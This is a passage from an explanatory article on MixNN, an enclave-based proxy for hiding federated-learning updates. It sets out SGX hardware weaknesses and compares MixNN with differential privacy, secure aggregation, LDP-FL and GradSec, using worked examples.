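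An operator who obtained either kind of key could defeat MixNN. The operator could use an attestation key to run an ordinary program in place of the proxy and convince participants that it was a genuine enclave, or use the proxy's private key to decrypt each update as it arrived. MixNN's side-channel measures would not protect the attestation key, because it belongs to Intel's part of the system, not to the proxy.

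Intel says in its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement that its protections do not cover physical attacks of this type. It lists third-generation Xeon server processors as affected by the earlier attacks, and fourth-generation, fifth-generation and Xeon 6 processors as affected by the newer one. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a microcode update cannot fix the encryption in existing processors. MixNN's threat model includes an operator who physically monitors the machine's memory accesses, so MixNN relies on SGX for protection that Intel does not promise.

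The MixNN prototype may have been safer from these attacks than a modern version would be. The preprint's experiments ran on a laptop, and the older SGX design for personal computers resisted the attacks because its encryption varied with every write. Intel has since deprecated SGX on its latest desktop processors and kept it on servers, according to *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026). Chuang and colleagues note that the server design raised the limit on encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. That would give the proxy plenty of room for a full round of updates, but the new design also introduced the deterministic encryption.

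The attacker needs physical access to install the device, so a proxy in a well-guarded data centre is harder to attack. Some services that rely on enclaves have started to check that their machines are in such places. A non-profit could rent a server from a cloud company, and participants would then have to trust the company to keep its machines secure. If a volunteer ran the proxy at home, participants would have to trust the volunteer.

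## How does MixNN compare with differential privacy and secure aggregation?

Differential privacy and secure aggregation are the two best-known ways to protect updates, and neither needs an enclave. In differential privacy, the participants or the server add random noise to limit what anyone can learn about one person. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the updates.

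| | MixNN | Secure aggregation | Differential privacy, participants add noise | Differential privacy, server adds noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the server sees | Every participant's layers, without names | Only the sum | Each participant's noisy update | Each participant's exact update |
| Guarantee | No numerical bound | Nothing leaks beyond the sum | A limit on what each update reveals | A limit on what the released model reveals |
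| Whom participants must trust | The enclave and its maker | Enough of the other participants | Their own devices | The server |
| Main cost | Running a proxy | Extra messages and a server that takes part | A large loss of accuracy | A smaller loss of accuracy |

### What differential privacy guarantees

A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data and any set S of possible outputs,

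Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In differential privacy, ε limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result, and δ allows the probability to exceed that limit by a small amount. Suppose an observer would draw some conclusion about you 1% of the time if your data were absent. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, taking part can raise that to at most 2.7%. With ε = 10, the allowed increase is a factor of about 22,000, so the calculated bound exceeds 100% and gives no useful limit. The guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows, including everyone else's data.

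Differential privacy can hide the influence of a single record or of everything on a participant's device. Hiding the influence of any one record doesn't prevent attribute inference, because a trait such as the phone owner's gender may affect every motion recording on the phone. Protection against ∇Sim therefore requires differential privacy that covers the whole device.

Differentially private training usually has two steps. The first is clipping, which shortens any update g that is longer than a chosen limit C:

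g ← g × min(1, C / ‖g‖)

With a clipping limit of C = 5, the update (6, 8), which has length 10, becomes (3, 4). The second step adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation s proportional to C. Without clipping, an unusually large update could stand out from any fixed amount of noise.

If the server adds noise with standard deviation s once to the sum of n updates, the noise in the average has standard deviation s/n. Participants who don't trust the server can each add noise of the same size to their own updates instead. These errors only partly cancel, so the noise in the average has standard deviation s/√n. With 10,000 participants, that is s/100 instead of s/10,000, which makes the model much noisier.

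### Why MixNN's noise baseline is a weak test

Boutet and colleagues compared MixNN with a baseline in which participants added noise of standard deviation 1 to every parameter. The preprint reports no clipping and no ε. Without a limit on the size of each update, this noise doesn't guarantee any particular level of differential privacy.

A standard formula shows how much depends on that limit. If swapping one participant's update for another can move it by at most Δ, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ gives, for ε below 1,

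ε = Δ √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / σ

With σ = 1, δ = 0.00001 and Δ = 0.2, ε is about 0.97, which is a strong guarantee for one round. Without a limit on Δ, ε is unbounded.

Clipping would also have made the ∇Sim attack harder. It measures how far an update points in a few particular directions, and noise of standard deviation 1 on every parameter also has standard deviation 1 along any single direction. An update of length 10 can easily stand out against that noise, but clipping it to length 0.1 would hide it.

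Calibration can also make a large difference to accuracy. In *LDP-FL*, Sun, Qian and Chen (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 model with 500 participants who randomised their parameters at ε = 10. Accuracy was 60.37% when the scheme fitted the assumed range of values to each layer, but only 14.28%, little better than guessing among ten classes, when it used the same range for every layer. MixNN's baseline also used the same noise for every layer.

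A fair test would clip the updates, try several noise levels and plot accuracy against the attack's success. It would also include noise added by the server, or by participants under secure aggregation. MixNN might still be more accurate, because its tests had only 16 to 40 participants per round, too few for averaging to remove much of the noise. Athanasiou and colleagues also note that noise stops source inference only by severely reducing accuracy.

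Differential privacy would offer a bound on privacy loss that MixNN does not. With MixNN, an attacker who knows every other participant's layers can identify the target's by elimination.

### How secure aggregation hides individual updates

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a protocol developed at Google. Each pair of participants agrees on a random number, called a mask. One adds the mask to their value and the other subtracts it from theirs.

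The layer-1 values in the earlier example are 1, 2 and 6. A and B share the mask 5, A and C share −3, and B and C share 4.

| | Value | Masks | Server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +5 − 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | −5 + 4 | 1 |
| C | 6 | +3 − 4 | 5 |
| **Sum** | **9** | **0** | **9** |

The server divides 9 by 3 and gets the correct average, but it can't work out the individual values, because with other masks the values 4, 4 and 1 would also produce the messages 3, 1 and 5. In the real protocol, participants first convert their parameters to whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock. They draw the masks evenly from the whole range, so each message looks random.

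Under MixNN, the server would receive 2, 6 and 1, and would know that somebody sent the 6 but not who. This matters more when a layer holds thousands of numbers. Bonawitz and colleagues give the example of a phone keyboard whose network has parameters that change only if the user has typed a particular word. With secure aggregation, the server learns that at least one participant typed the word. MixNN would forward the layer containing those parameters intact, so the server would see which words one unnamed person had typed. If those words included a surname, a street and an employer, leaving out the person's name would protect them very little.

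If a participant drops out, the masks no longer all cancel. Without C's message, the server adds 3 and 1 and gets 4, although A's and B's values sum to 3. Participants therefore split the secrets that generate their masks into shares and distribute them in advance, so that enough of the others can rebuild a missing participant's masks. But if C's message is only late, the server could remove the rebuilt masks from it and read the 6. To prevent this, each participant adds a second, private mask. The others will help the server remove either C's shared masks or C's private one, but never both.

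Participants must trust that not too many of the others are helping the server. If B and C both helped it, the server could subtract 2 and 6 from 9 and find A's value. The initial key exchange is also a weak point, because phones usually cannot contact one another directly and have to exchange keys through the server. Bonawitz and colleagues accept that an actively malicious server could interfere with this exchange, and suggest having outsiders audit this small part of the code or running it in attested hardware.

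Secure aggregation roughly doubles the data that participants send. The data grew to 1.73 times its original size with 1,024 participants and about a million parameters, and to 1.98 times with 16,384 participants and about 17 million parameters. According to *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019), the protocol can tolerate a third of the devices dropping out, and an attacker who controls a third of them and sees everything on the server.

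Newer secure aggregation protocols are faster than the original. In the original, every participant exchanges keys with every other, so the server's work grows with the square of the number of participants. *DisAgg* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) instead has a small committee of participants add up secret shares of the updates. With 100,000 participants and 100,000 parameters, it was 4.6 times as fast as the best earlier protocol.

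### What the average still reveals

Like MixNN, secure aggregation leaves the average unprotected. *Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone* describes an attack that needs only this average. The attacker subtracts one round's shared model from the next to get the participants' combined update, then uses a classifier to detect whether a property such as gender was present in the training data. On an unprotected model, the attack scored 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

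The attack doesn't identify who has the trait, so it is less harmful in a group of thousands than in a group of three hospitals. Of the three methods, only differential privacy limits this leak, because its noise remains in the average.

### Will servers cooperate?

The MixNN preprint calls secure aggregation similar to MixNN in that the server learns only the aggregate, but of the two, only secure aggregation has this property. Boutet and colleagues concede that secure aggregation has a low overhead, but object that the server has to take part. They argue that few companies will pay for such protection and that a server trying to spy on participants will certainly not adopt it. They conclude that such solutions are "not deployed in practice".

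MixNN cites private information retrieval as a precedent. This technique lets someone fetch a database entry without revealing which one, and few services have adopted it. The comparison is not very close, because private retrieval generally makes a server process its whole database for every request, whereas secure aggregation mostly adds messages to a computation the server performs anyway.

Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, contradicts the claim about deployment. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023), Google researchers reported training and deploying more than twenty models with differential privacy, two of them also with secure aggregation. Athanasiou and colleagues (2026) add that Google and the browser company Brave have also used shuffling. Mehmood and colleagues call secure aggregation "widely adopted" for federated learning, though that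 doesn't show how many commercial products use it.

Companies can have their own reasons to pay for protection. *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2024) describes MELLODDY, a drug-discovery project that used privacy-preserving federated learning and that the European Union and pharmaceutical companies funded together. Competing drug companies have an interest in keeping their data from one another and could refuse to join without protection.

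The other half of the argument is stronger. Secure aggregation and server-added noise protect participants only if the server agrees to use them, whereas MixNN works without the server's cooperation. Among the other methods in the table, only noise added by the participants themselves shares this advantage.

MixNN still requires a change to the software on each participant's device, because the update must be encrypted with the enclave's key and an ordinary app would encrypt it for its own server. If the operator also writes the app, participants may be unable to make that change. The operator could also require a login with each update or reject traffic from the proxy. MixNN therefore works better when the operator is indifferent to privacy than when the operator is determined to spy on participants.

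### LDP-FL and GradSec

LDP-FL, which appeared the year before the MixNN preprint, already split up participants' models. Each participant protects their parameters before they leave the device by replacing each one with one of two values, chosen at random so that its expected value equals the original parameter. With a permitted range of −0.075 to 0.075 and ε = 1, a parameter of 0.03 becomes 0.162 with probability 0.59 and −0.162 otherwise. The participant then sends each parameter separately, after a random delay and through an anonymous connection such as Tor.

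This approach splits updates more finely than MixNN and needs no proxy that handles them unencrypted. But the server must accept parameters one at a time, and participants need a reliable way to stay anonymous. With 100 participants and ε = 1, the model reached 96.24% accuracy on MNIST, about one percentage point lower than without noise.

The ε in these results covers one parameter in one round. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the total would be Tdε for T rounds and d parameters if the server could link parameters from the same person. For 10 rounds and 10,000 parameters at ε = 1, that is 100,000, which is no meaningful protection. They argue that the smaller figure is enough because the server cannot make that link. Anonymity can strengthen a privacy guarantee, but it doesn't justify counting thousands of reports about one person's data as one.

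*Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone*, by Aghiles Ait Messaoud, Sonia Ben Mokhtar, Vlad Nitu and Valerio Schiavoni, presents GradSec, a defence against an attacker who controls a participant's device, for example through malware, and reads the gradients during training. GradSec assumes that enclaves or secure aggregation already protect the server side. MixNN addresses a different attacker, since it assumes that devices are safe and the server is not.

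TrustZone, the protected area in many phone processors, typically gives applications only 3 to 5 MB of secure memory, so GradSec trains only the most revealing layers there. In a five-layer network, protecting the second layer was enough to stop an attacker from reconstructing training images, and training took 20% longer. Protecting the last layer lowered a membership attack's score only from 0.95 to 0.85, and training took about three times as long. To counter property inference, GradSec protected two adjacent layers at a time and changed which two from round to round, which reduced the attack's score from 0.99 to 0.78.

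### Can the methods be combined?

In *UnlinkableDFL*, Feng, Grübl and colleagues (2026) sort defences by what they hide. Differentially private training limits what an attacker can learn about who or what was in the training data, MixNN changes the contents of updates, and anonymous networks hide who is communicating with whom. Their own system hides who sent each piece of a model, but they found that a recipient could still use patterns in the contents as fingerprints. Combining defences therefore makes sense in principle.

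Differential privacy combines easily with MixNN. If participants clip their updates and add enough noise before sending them, mixing cannot weaken the privacy guarantee, because no later processing of the noisy updates can weaken it. But the noise would reduce the model's accuracy as much as it would without MixNN.

Secure aggregation allows a better compromise. Each participant adds noise of only s/√n, which is too little to protect one update, but the protocol reveals only the sum of the updates, where the noise adds up to s. The final model is as accurate as if a trusted server had added the noise. This would not work with MixNN, because its server would see each layer with only its small share of noise. The method also relies on participants to add their share, as Takagi and Hasegawa (2025) point out in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*. If half of them left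 it out, the total noise would fall to about 0.71s.

GradSec could protect the device, while MixNN or secure aggregation protects the update after it leaves the device. But with GradSec, the server chooses which layers to protect and accepts only devices with suitable hardware, so MixNN would no longer be independent of the server if it were combined with GradSec.

An enclave can also do the aggregation itself. Takagi and Hasegawa describe enclaves that add up participants' updates, add noise if required, and release only the result. MixNN's proxy could do this without any change to the server. Instead of forwarding 2, 6 and 1, it could forward their average, 3, three times. The server would calculate the same average without receiving any individual layer.

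The MixNN preprint doesn't discuss this option, which would also solve two of MixNN's other problems. The proxy would only need to store a running total and the update being added, about 54 MB for the CIFAR10 network instead of 430 MB for a full round. The server could also use weighted averages, because identical copies have the same average whatever the weights. But the server could no longer take a median instead of a mean, and an operator could easily spot the identical updates and reject them.
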